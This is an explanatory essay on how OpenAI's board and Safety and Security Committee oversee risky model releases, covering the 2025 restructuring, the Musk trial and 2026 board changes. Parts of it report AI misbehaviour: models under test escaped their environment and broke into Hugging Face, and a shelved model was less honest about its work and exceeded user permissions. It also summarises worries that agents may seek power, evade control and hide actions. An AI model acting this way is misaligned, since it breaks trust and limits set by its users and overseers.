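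OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious AI risks.

### How the committee scored in a study of twelve companies

On paper, OpenAI's committee compares well with board oversight at other AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish them. The paper is a revised version of a study from December 2025. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored governance, another scored the remaining areas, and two more reviewed all the scores. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework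 of one of the companies, G42.

Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. But OpenAI scored 90% on whether a board committee oversees risk decisions, the same as the South Korean company Naver. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received safety reports and approved changes to the policy but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

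A separate criterion covered oversight bodies outside the board. Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI scored 0%. The two criteria have equal weight, so the combined oversight score is 50% for Anthropic and 45% for OpenAI. The board committee scores alone give a misleading impression of the gap between the two companies.

OpenAI earned its 90% for the passage that lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them. Naver earned the same score for the stronger commitment that its board or the board's risk management committee makes the final decision. Companies earn credit on this criterion for having a board-level body with a described role, but the criterion does not measure how hard it would be for that body to stop a release. OpenAI also scored 0% for internal audit, through which directors could have learned whether staff were following the framework.

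Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored companies' written commitments, not their actions. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company with good practices that it hasn't published can also score badly. OpenAI's 90% is therefore evidence that it had described a committee clearly, but not that the committee had ever refused anything.

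### Committee members who also sit on the board

All four members of the September committee were also directors of OpenAI, which weakens the committee's claim to independence. They approve budgets and strategy and work with the chief executive on many other matters. If they delay a release, they may disrupt plans they approved, and they then have to keep working with the colleagues they obstructed. The Oracle ruling rested on a similar concern about close ties.

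The best argument for a committee made up only of directors is that only directors can bind the company. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, a committee like the one formed in May 2024 could only advise, because five of its members were not directors. A panel of outside scientists would have been more independent, but it also could only have advised, unless a contract or regulator made its decisions binding.

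This kind of overlap is normal on corporate boards. For example, the directors on an audit committee, who check the company's accounts, also sit on the full board. Companies usually deal with the problem by keeping executives off the committee, as OpenAI did in September 2024. Directors have another advantage over outside advisers, since they can raise a safety concern when the board discusses the chief executive's pay or future.

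The reply is convincing on why the members should be directors, but it includes no reason why the rest of the board should control which directors serve. OpenAI announced no fixed terms for the committee's members and no requirement that the board give a reason for replacing them. If a simple majority could still change a committee, as under the 2016 bylaws, Altman and the four other directors outside the committee had enough votes in September 2024 to replace all its members.

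## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the attorneys general and the Musk trial

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with its own board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to choose that board and kept the Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had insisted on both terms. In spring 2026, a federal jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and found that he had sued too late.

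### From the first plan to the final one

OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder.

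Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring to Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, gave LAist a more ordinary explanation, that nonprofits find it hard to raise capital and pay staff in equity. The two explanations are compatible, because investors who had watched a nonprofit board dismiss the chief executive without warning had good reason to want a different structure before putting in more money.

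Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. The campaign group Public Citizen urged both to be tougher, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

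In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The office of Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings credits her and California Attorney General Rob Bonta with the change. That October Jennings formally stated that she did not object to the restructuring, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan". This was the first change to OpenAI's oversight in which anyone outside the company had a formal say. But neither attorney general chose any new directors, and the only director named in their terms for the restructuring is Zico Kolter, the head of the Safety and Security Committee.

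### One group of directors on two boards

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation also received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation would keep control of the board through its Class N stock even if it sold the whole 26%.

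That is true of appointments but less so of removals. The company's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The foundation's 26% stake is too small to block such a vote alone, but if each share carries one vote and the foundation opposes a removal, supporters need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74). If the foundation held no ordinary shares, investors could remove directors far more easily, although the foundation would still choose the replacements.

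The restructuring left the foundation's directors mostly supervising themselves. In October 2025, all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As foundation directors they owe loyalty to the charity's mission, but as company directors they normally have to balance that mission against the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain warned that if they were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered similar powers in February 2025 to fend off a hostile bid from Musk.

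The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, though it lasted only five days. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the foundation's directors as people who largely defer to Altman. That may be right, but boards vote in private, so outsiders know almost nothing about how these directors vote.

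The restructuring ended the nonprofit foundation's direct management of the commercial business, its claim to profits above the investors' cap and its right to govern artificial general intelligence. The foundation's authority over artificial general intelligence is now limited to choosing directors and approving safety decisions.

The foundation's new wealth also creates a conflict of interest. The foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which takes effect if the company's share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain worried that this would bias the committee towards fast releases, because it understood that the price had to reach the target within 15 years. OpenAI describes the condition as a tenfold increase "after 15 years", which could mean that only the price at the end counts, in which case the warrant gives less reason to hurry. But the foundation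 already holds most of its wealth in shares of the company it is supposed to restrain, so it would still lose money if a long delay hurt the share price.

### A new rule for dismissing the chief executive

The restructuring also changed the vote needed to dismiss Altman. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough before. The source is *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), in which the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks summarizes an analysis that David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, prepared for the trial.

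Whether the rule makes Altman harder to fire, as the newsletter says, depends on the size of the board. If he is the only employee among eight directors, the new rule requires five votes, two-thirds of the other seven, and the old rule also required five, a majority of all eight. With nine directors, the new rule requires six votes and the old one five. The new rule would have made it easier for the November 2023 board to dismiss Altman, because any two of the three nonemployee directors could have done so without Ilya Sutskever's vote.

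Giving the company's board the decision to dismiss the chief executive matters more, because Kolter has no vote there. The foundation can still bring about a dismissal by replacing enough company directors and leaving the decision to the new ones. Unless the foundation's bylaws provide otherwise, a simple majority of its directors could do this, but they would have to be willing to remove one another from the company's board.

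### What the attorneys general required

Delaware and California secured largely the same terms. The five below bear most directly on who oversees OpenAI's safety decisions.

| Subject | Condition | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | The Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The foundation, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general, by taking the foundation to court |
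| The committee's chair | The chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get | The attorneys general, through the foundation |
| Directors on one board | Within a year, at least two directors, including the chair, serve only on the foundation's board | The attorneys general, through the foundation |
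| Priority of the mission | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The foundation, by removing directors; stockholders with enough shares to sue; the attorneys general, through the foundation |
| Notice | The foundation warns the attorneys general before major changes in governance; California gets 21 days for some of them | The attorneys general, who can go to court before or after the change |

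California's terms are in a signed memorandum of understanding whose only parties are the California Attorney General and the nonprofit. The San Francisco Superior Court settles any disputes about it, and neither side can end it alone. Many of the promises concern what the company will do, so if the company breaks one, Bonta's office would apparently have to sue the foundation, which would then have to make its subsidiary comply. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit. This is common in corporate groups, but here the nonprofit was promising to supervise the company that employed the person signing for it.

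Delaware issued its statement unilaterally, backed by Jennings's general authority to make charity directors perform their duties. She said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Both attorneys general are elected and have many other responsibilities, so enforcement will depend partly on who holds the two offices and how much they care about AI.

Stockholders with enough shares can also sue over the company's duties, but most would profit from an early release, so they are unlikely to complain that directors paid too much attention to profit. The foundation is the exception, but its directors would be suing over decisions they had made themselves as directors of the company.

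#### The power to halt a release

The memorandum partly settles whether the committee can delay a release by itself or needs the full board. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to delay a release. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

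Kolter was more cautious in an interview with The Associated Press. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). A request is weaker than an order, although he may have been speaking loosely. The contract would show whether the committee can order a delay, and the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority might too. OpenAI had published neither by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

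OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Decisions about a model that could help someone build a weapon clearly count, but it is debatable whether decisions about a military contract or a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence do. If the company classifies something as an ordinary product decision, the committee has no right to approve it and directors can consider stockholders' returns.

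#### The chair and the directors on one board

The chair's right to observe helps address the complaint that the old board had to rely on Altman for information. Kolter can hear the company's directors discuss a launch and read what they read. But he still depends on what executives choose to tell those directors, and he can't vote in their meetings.

His position is not secure either, because the memorandum named him as chair at the time of the restructuring but gave him no fixed term, and his successor only has to meet the one-board condition. The OpenAI Foundation has until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only the foundation. It has since appointed the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and he is only an observer on the company's board.

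Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers. The company's board itself decides which of its directors are independent.

#### Notice to the attorneys general

The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission or a reduction of the foundation's Class N rights. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change and charge their reasonable costs to the foundation. He cannot veto the change, but he has three weeks to ask a court to stop it.

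The foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and does not require notice of changes to the committee's membership. A plan like Roosevelt's, which would have changed only the Supreme Court's membership, might therefore not trigger California's notice requirement. Delaware's summary refers more broadly to "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing most of a committee.

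The agreements also require members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware law would not otherwise require. Not For Private Gain concluded that the attorneys general now have authority over less of OpenAI's business but may supervise it more actively than before.

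### If the company wants a release and the committee refuses

Suppose the foundation has nine directors. Eight of them also sit on the company's board, and the ninth chairs the Safety and Security Committee, whose other three members come from the eight. The numbers are made up, but the overlap matches the one in October 2025. Altman wants to release a model, and the company's board supports him five to three, with the three directors who sit on the committee voting against. The committee then votes unanimously to halt the release until the company adds safeguards.

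The company's board cannot overrule the committee if the contract gives the committee the approval right that the memorandum describes. It is less clear whether the foundation's board can. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, lets "the board" reverse release decisions made by executives. Neither the framework nor the memorandum covers a decision by the committee to stop a release.

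The five directors who want the release may be able to replace the committee's members instead of overruling them. They hold five of the nine votes on the foundation's board, which would normally be enough to change a committee. They could keep the chair and replace the other three members with directors from their own side, who would then outvote the chair three to one and give the company its approval.

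A second director who serves only the foundation could prevent this, depending on how OpenAI fills the position. If a new person joins both the foundation's board and the committee and supports the halt, the foundation's directors split five to five, and the motion to change the committee fails. If one of the existing eight gives up their company seat, the vote is still five to four.

Investors have less influence over the committee. With a two-thirds vote, they could remove up to two of the company's eight directors in a year. Both could be committee members, but they would keep their places on the foundation's board and on the committee.

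If the company releases the model anyway, the foundation could sue it for breach of contract, but the same five directors control the foundation and would probably vote against a lawsuit. An attorney general is more likely to sue. Bonta's office could argue in San Francisco that the foundation had broken the memorandum, and Jennings could argue that its directors had breached their duty to the charity's beneficiaries. Jennings could make a similar claim if the five had packed the committee to get its approval, since charity directors may not use even a lawful power to serve someone else's interests. Investors who lost money because of a halt would have a weak case because the company's certificate excludes their returns from safety decisions.

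Before the attorneys general could act, they would have to learn that the safety committee had refused something. Neither set of published terms requires OpenAI to report the committee's refusals, and a quarterly meeting could come weeks after a launch. A court order would also be of little use once the company had published a model's weights. The agreements therefore work mostly by deterrence, because five directors who replaced a safety committee just after it refused their request would have to explain, possibly under oath, how they had considered only the mission.

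### Musk's claims

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by using donations for a purpose other than the one they were given for, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Local News Matters, he wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, which he said should go to the charity. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to unwind past transactions where necessary. Musk had founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, so if he had won everything he asked for, a judge would have changed OpenAI's leadership at a competitor's request.

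The trial lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury. Its verdict did not bind her, but she said she would very likely follow it.

### The experts on nonprofit custom

Schizer, an expert witness with no firsthand knowledge of the events, testified for Musk that OpenAI had departed from the customary practices of nonprofits. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume a set of facts, and Schizer said what they would mean if Molo proved them.

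Molo asked Schizer to assume, for example, that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is central to OpenAI's mission, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also said a board cannot tolerate a chief executive who gives it incomplete or unreliable information. These standards are sensible, but the example resembles a claim in Sutskever's memo that Sutskever had not checked, so Schizer's conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence that the assumed events happened.

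Schizer's other main criticism was that the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it received in return. On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether lack of money kept it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job.

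John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, called Schizer's evidence repeatedly mistaken and in places flatly wrong. He objected that Schizer had called the transactions unfair without calculations to support some of his opinions. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Coates said OpenAI had turned $60 million into $200 billion, which he called very rare. His objection about the missing calculations is strong, because showing that someone sold too cheaply requires an estimate of the right price. But the growth doesn't show that the nonprofit got a fair share, and it is irrelevant to whether the directors were independent when they agreed to the terms.

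Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, examined the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. He added that a subsidiary can be larger than its parent, as with the trust that runs a school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey chocolate company. In most of these cases, the nonprofit had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has over the company.

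The 92% figure concerns a point that was hardly in dispute, since Molo told the jury that Musk had not opposed a for-profit subsidiary that supported the nonprofit. Hemel's comparison of control is more relevant and weakens the idea that OpenAI's structure is unusually lax. However, legal control means little if the parent's directors also run the subsidiary, and the reported testimony does not cover how many of the 100 charities had nearly the same board as their subsidiary. Hershey is also an imperfect comparison, because a school can do its work whatever happens in the chocolate business, whereas OpenAI's charitable mission is to make sure its subsidiary's main product benefits humanity.

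### What OpenAI's directors said under oath

Kolter, one of two current directors who gave evidence about the new structure, testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its questions had slowed releases on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Six months earlier he had refused to discuss such cases with The Associated Press, citing confidentiality, so Musk's lawsuit produced the first public evidence that the committee had used its power. Outsiders don't know which models were delayed or why, so they can't tell whether the committee had stopped something the executives badly wanted. If nobody objected, the delays may have done the company little harm, or the executives may have accepted the committee's authority.

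Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit employed anyone on AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, which the foundation does not need in order to supervise. But his answer left out the responsibility for overseeing safety that the attorneys general had given the foundation only months before. Not For Private Gain found no public sign, as late as September 2026, that the foundation had any staff to help the committee. If it had none, the committee's four part-time directors would be relying on the company's employees to check the company's work.

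### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had brought his claims after the legal deadline, which KTVU reported as two to three years. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The jury decided the case on a deadline, so it did not have to choose between Schizer and Coates, or determine whether Altman had misled the old board, whether the nonprofit had sold its interests too cheaply, or whether the directors who approved the 2025 restructuring were independent of Altman. OpenAI's win therefore doesn't mean that a court examined and approved its governance.

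Now that Musk's lawsuit has been dismissed, the two attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, are likely to be the next to test the board's independence. Unless Musk wins his appeal, the restructuring stands and he can't use this case to remove Altman. Jennings and Bonta were not parties to the lawsuit, so they can still sue the foundation's directors for failing to supervise the company. California's memorandum also expressly preserves the state's rights if OpenAI's information proves false.

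## OpenAI in 2026: new directors and a committee under test

In the year after the restructuring, OpenAI lost one director and appointed three. The last, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, six days after OpenAI released a model it had rated at the highest risk level in its own framework. That summer and autumn, OpenAI also paused training twice and cancelled the release of another model. The committee exists for decisions like these, but outsiders still can't tell what part it played.

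### Changes to the two boards

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Larry Summers resigns | Revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein |
| 21 July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join the boards of the foundation and the company | Experience in running large institutions and using technology to widen access to services |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee | Expertise in AI alignment and in testing advanced models for the government |

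Summers's resignation, which GeekWire reported, had no visible connection to a dispute over OpenAI's governance.

Vélez founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince is the chief executive of the American bank BNY. When the OpenAI Foundation announced their appointments, it praised their "disciplined governance" and their philanthropy but did not mention a share listing. According to NeoFeed, however, the company said it wanted executives who had led large listed companies as it prepared to go public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, said the listing could come as early as late 2026 and added that Vince would chair the audit committee. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) cited Bloomberg for a date as soon as 2027.

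A company that plans to sell shares to the public needs directors who can supervise its accounts, so these appointments have an ordinary explanation. Vince was also once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, a job that involves blocking some profitable business. But the foundation listed no AI safety experience for either man, and both can vote on who sits on the safety committee.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported. The timing was probably a coincidence, because OpenAI could hardly have recruited two bank chiefs in the few days after the break-in became known.

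The departures reported in early October were of executives. India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* lists Fidji Simo, who had joined the board in March 2024, among several senior leaders who had left the company or become advisers.

OpenAI's two 2026 announcements name five current directors of the foundation: Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards; Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee; and the three newcomers. The announcements do not list the other directors. Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone were all directors in September 2024, when the safety committee consisted of Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone. If the last three still serve on it, Christiano is its fifth member.

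### Christiano's view of the risk

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, and is a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

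On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term. His argument starts from the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of this research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in AI would also improve the systems doing the research. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

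His second concern is how companies train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Developers reward agents for succeeding, and an agent that learns to maximize its reward might also learn to seek power, evade human control and hide what it has done. Researchers have long discussed this as a theoretical possibility, and Christiano thinks the incidents of 2026 suggest it is more than that. If companies build superintelligent systems before solving this problem, he expects people to lose control permanently, in which case "most people could die".

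In a footnote, he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these figures subjective beliefs that no precise model supports. About 11 of the 15 percentage points fall in the second and third years, so by his estimate the committee still has some time to make a difference.

Christiano wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular". He was declining to say whether OpenAI was better or worse than its competitors. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but said he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took the problem.

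He also wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and every other AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His reputation and his colleagues' good intentions don't meet that standard, because outsiders can't verify what either leads to.

### His seat and his recusal

The OpenAI Foundation made Christiano a full director of the foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore vote on who sits on the company's board, but not on whether that board dismisses Altman. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards, which is correct only for the foundation's.

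Christiano's seat only on the foundation's board has an advantage, because he owes his loyalty to the charity's mission alone. He is also the second foundation-only director that the attorneys general required, so OpenAI had to fill the position regardless of what happened that summer. The foundation's announcement links the appointment to its commitments to the two states. But OpenAI's choice of such an outspoken person and his place on the safety committee are both evidence of repair, because the published terms required neither.

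According to a footnote at the end of the announcement, Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Senior technical adviser is his government job, so the recusal applies to his work for the government, and he can still judge OpenAI's models as a member of the committee. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which relays a TechCrunch report, interprets the footnote the same way and predicts that the recusal will not calm widespread concern about the industry's influence on AI policy.

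The recusal addresses the most obvious conflict, since Christiano will not test models from OpenAI or its competitors for the government while he oversees the company. But he can apparently still advise officials on general questions that affect OpenAI, such as what safety standards should apply to all developers. Adding him to OpenAI's internal oversight also means that the government loses one of its most experienced evaluators for testing these companies' models.

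### Who paused the training?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses "we" throughout when describing these decisions and names neither the board nor the committee. Management very likely made them, because under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework such decisions belong to the chief executive or his delegate, and executives don't need a committee's permission to be more careful. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, assumed that the choices behind the original test had "presumably landed on Altman's desk". He offered no evidence, but his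 assumption is consistent with the framework.

The restart is a better test of the committee than the pause. Few people would object to stopping work after a break-in, but restarting required someone to judge whether the new protections were good enough, while each week of delay was presumably expensive. OpenAI said it resumed training after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It did not say who set those requirements or who decided that the company had met them.

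The incident also exposed a gap in the committee's mandate. Its best-documented power is to delay a release, but the models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them internally with some of their usual restrictions on hacking reduced. OpenAI wrote that, according to tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. A committee that reviewed only launches could have approved excellent safeguards for those products without asking whether OpenAI also used them in internal testing. The "effective approval right" in California's memorandum may cover internal testing as well, depending on the unpublished contract between the foundation and the company.

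OpenAI paused again in late September, after further incidents in which its agents behaved unexpectedly. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* described a temporary halt to training some of the company's most advanced models. Like other press accounts, it attributed the decision to OpenAI without naming who made it.

### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

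OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it in the following days, while only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

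Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release under the Preparedness Framework. It did not mention a vote or review by the committee in that statement either.

The evidence left room for disagreement. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests written to get around its restrictions, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59%. This is a big improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model itself. OpenAI was relying on other protections, such as automatic monitoring, to stop those. A safety committee would reasonably have asked how often all the protections failed at once, and who besides OpenAI had checked.

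According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Cadena 3, the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. That is a stronger power than Kolter described in 2025, when he said the committee could "request" delays. If TechCrunch is right, OpenAI could not have released Astra against the committee's wishes. The members at the time would then share responsibility for the release, whether they voted for it or allowed it, but Christiano would not, because he joined six days later.

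### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done and sometimes went beyond what the user had permitted.

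Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview. The same account attributes the decision to "the company" and doesn't mention the board or the committee. All the public evidence suggests that management made the decision, but Jain's interview doesn't prove that managers made it alone, since companies often let the person who knows the evidence best speak to the press.

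The decision was a setback for OpenAI, which had planned the release for October and announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The setback was limited, though. Israel National News reported that OpenAI had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said that more would follow soon.

Helen Toner called the delay "a good decision on their part" in an NPR interview that WBOI published as *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. She also said all the leading companies were improvising, because there is no settled science on how to develop such systems safely, and that competition made it hard to trust them.

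OpenAI deserves credit for the cancellation, but it is weak evidence of whether the committee would block a release. When managers themselves decide to hold back a model, the directors have nothing to refuse. A real test would be a release that Altman wanted and the committee opposed.

| Decision | Who the public accounts say decided | Board or committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause after the July break-in, and the restart on 28 August | "We", in OpenAI's own account | Not mentioned in that account |
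| Limited release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | "We", in OpenAI's own account | TechCrunch says the committee had the last word, but reports no vote |
| Second training pause, late September | OpenAI, in press accounts | Unknown |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | "The company", with its head of safety systems explaining why | Unknown |

The committee may have been active in all four cases, since its two earlier requests for a delay also stayed private until Kolter testified about them. By the time of Christiano's appointment, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view, according to Cadena 3. The public record would look the same whether the committee ordered the first pause, agreed to it afterwards or only heard about it.

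### What the committee can find out

The committee depends on staff to test models and report the results, and OpenAI reorganised that staff in the same months. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, reported that at the end of July, shortly after the break-in, the company broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in separate teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risks. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left.

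The new arrangement could work well, since specialists may understand a risk better when they work closely with the people building the product. But the committee now has to assemble the overview that one team used to provide, and its sources may report to managers with a launch date to meet. OpenAI cut the team as part of what it called a "streamlining process" ahead of its share listing, according to the same report. That month, it also added two bankers to its boards for the listing.

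David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, also resigned. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported on his essay for The Atlantic, in which he argued that the company fixed safety problems only after they appeared. He also wrote that OpenAI was growing with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear industry. He had considered staying to fight for a different approach, but thought the speed of work made success nearly impossible. Robinson is one former employee with a grievance against a policy, and others may disagree. His criticism is still relevant to the committee, because a body that reviews finished models just before launch is also likely to find problems late.

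Christiano should be harder to mislead than most directors. He has trained models and evaluated them for the government, so he can notice if a safety report omits a test it should contain. Kolter, the chair, has similar expertise, so the two can divide the reading and compare conclusions. This may be the appointment's most useful contribution, and it doesn't depend on any vote.

### What one vote can change

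How much Christiano's vote matters depends on what happens when the committee can't agree. Suppose it now has five members and needs a majority for each decision, and Christiano wants to stop a release.

If a release goes ahead unless the committee halts it, adding Christiano makes a halt easier. The old committee of four needed three votes to stop a model, so OpenAI could launch after a two-two split. The committee of five still needs three votes, but Christiano supplies one, so he has to persuade only two of his four colleagues.

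If a release needs the committee's approval, Christiano's vote does not make it easier to block. Two of the four original members could already block a launch, because the other two would fall short of the three votes needed to approve it. With Christiano on the committee, he and one colleague would lose by three votes to two, so he would still need two of the original four. The unpublished contract presumably specifies whether releases need the committee's approval.

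Christiano also has a vote on the foundation's board, which matters if a majority tries to replace the committee after losing an argument with it. In the hypothetical dispute used earlier to test the restructuring, a newcomer like him who sided with the committee produced a five-five tie, which was enough to protect it. But Vélez and Vince have also joined the board, and if both supported the release, the majority would win seven to five. Nobody outside knows how either would vote, and their appointments drew far less attention from people worried about AI safety than Christiano's did.

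### A check, or borrowed credibility?

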